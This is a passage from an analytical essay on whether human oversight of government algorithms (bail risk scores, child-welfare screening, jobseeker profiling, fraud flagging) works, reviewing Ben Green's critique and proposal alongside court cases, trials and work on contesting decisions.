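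Restrictions on purely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial systems, because judges and caseworkers already make the final decisions in those. Discretion doesn't help much if officials are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Oversight is usually considered "meaningful" if officials understand the algorithm, are allowed to disagree with it and consider other information. Green replies that officials who are allowed to disagree often do so in harmful ways. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Other studies found that automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

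He sees a basic contradiction in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's second charge is that oversight makes flawed algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that the court's original doubts return if it does.

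Promising human oversight also shifts blame to the staff who provide it. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for assessing jobseekers, but when people objected, it called the result a "second opinion" that staff would review. If such a system fails, managers and suppliers can blame the employee who accepted the result, although she chose neither the model nor her workload. The Dutch draft's warning about responsibility addresses the same danger.

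Green doesn't want to remove the humans. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages. An agency would first publish a report that answers these questions:

1. Is this a use that no government should allow, however accurate the algorithm is? Green counts facial recognition by the police among such uses.
2. How much discretion does the decision need, and how trustworthy is the algorithm? If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work. If it needs a lot and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone.
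3. In the cases between these, does the algorithm improve people's decisions, and can they oversee it? The agency would test this in experiments, first with lay people and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring after the launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology. Without good evidence, the agency would have to assume that oversight doesn't work.

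### Testing the proposal on the known cases

Later evidence supports much of Green's criticism, notably the results for the mid-Atlantic bail judges and for the European Commission's recruiters and bankers. Green acknowledges the main exception, Allegheny's hotline staff, who had information the model lacked. His argument is strongest where officials have no such information.

This also exposes a weakness in his experiments. Lay people reading invented case files can't listen to a caller, so a laboratory test could make oversight look useless in an office where it works. The later stage with real staff would have the same problem unless they were given the information they normally get.

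By Green's standard, the interim results from Dane County would not justify using the Public Safety Assessment, because judges who saw it did not make significantly better decisions. The case for the tool in the Colorado trial would be stronger, since children had fewer hospital visits when staff could see a score. But both results come from randomised trials in working agencies, which nobody could run if agencies had to prove a benefit before any real use. A rule that allowed a limited trial, and required the agency to stop if it found no benefit, would avoid this problem.

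Green's default also puts the burden of proof only on algorithms, so unaided officials can carry on as before, however badly they decide. He can answer that bail involves more than predicting misconduct, and that an algorithm adds new risks. But not using an algorithm does nothing to help a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains.

Advance approval can fail too. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that did not mention income averaging. Publishing the proposal, as Green would require, might have exposed the omission, because outside lawyers could have asked how the department would calculate fortnightly income. A report written before Allegheny's launch would not have described its database fault, because nobody knew about it, and people still had to deal with the wrong scores as they appeared.

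That is the best argument for keeping a way to dispute results after approval. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) accepts two of Green's points, that people often lack the information to use their right to intervention and that the human who intervenes may be biased, but concludes that organisations should still build in ways to contest decisions at every stage of a system's life. On this view, a citizen's objection is evidence for the developers as well as a request for a different result. Amsterdam's civil servants described how hard it is for a city to use objections as evidence.

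Keller and Drake, in Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), put more hope in organisations that bring cases in the public interest. Data-protection rights mostly serve the person whose data are involved, and a small harm to each of many people may give none of them a strong enough case. An organisation can choose a good example and challenge the rule behind it. Keller and Drake admit that such groups appoint themselves and need money and expertise.

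Experts on AI regulation see limits to both approaches. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 of them to advise a fictional benefit recipient whom a real French model had flagged for possible fraud. The experts distinguished going to court from using other channels, and acting alone from acting as a group. They also stressed that neither explanations nor a chance to contest decisions will help much if the policy behind the system is flawed, which is close to Green's view.

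The French model shows why individual disputes are not enough on their own. It scores about 13 million households, and the agency investigates about 100,000 flagged households a year. If 2% of those went to court, there would be 2,000 cases a year about one model. A single group case could address a fault common to those cases, but the group would need more than the kind of explanation CK won, which covers only one person's data.
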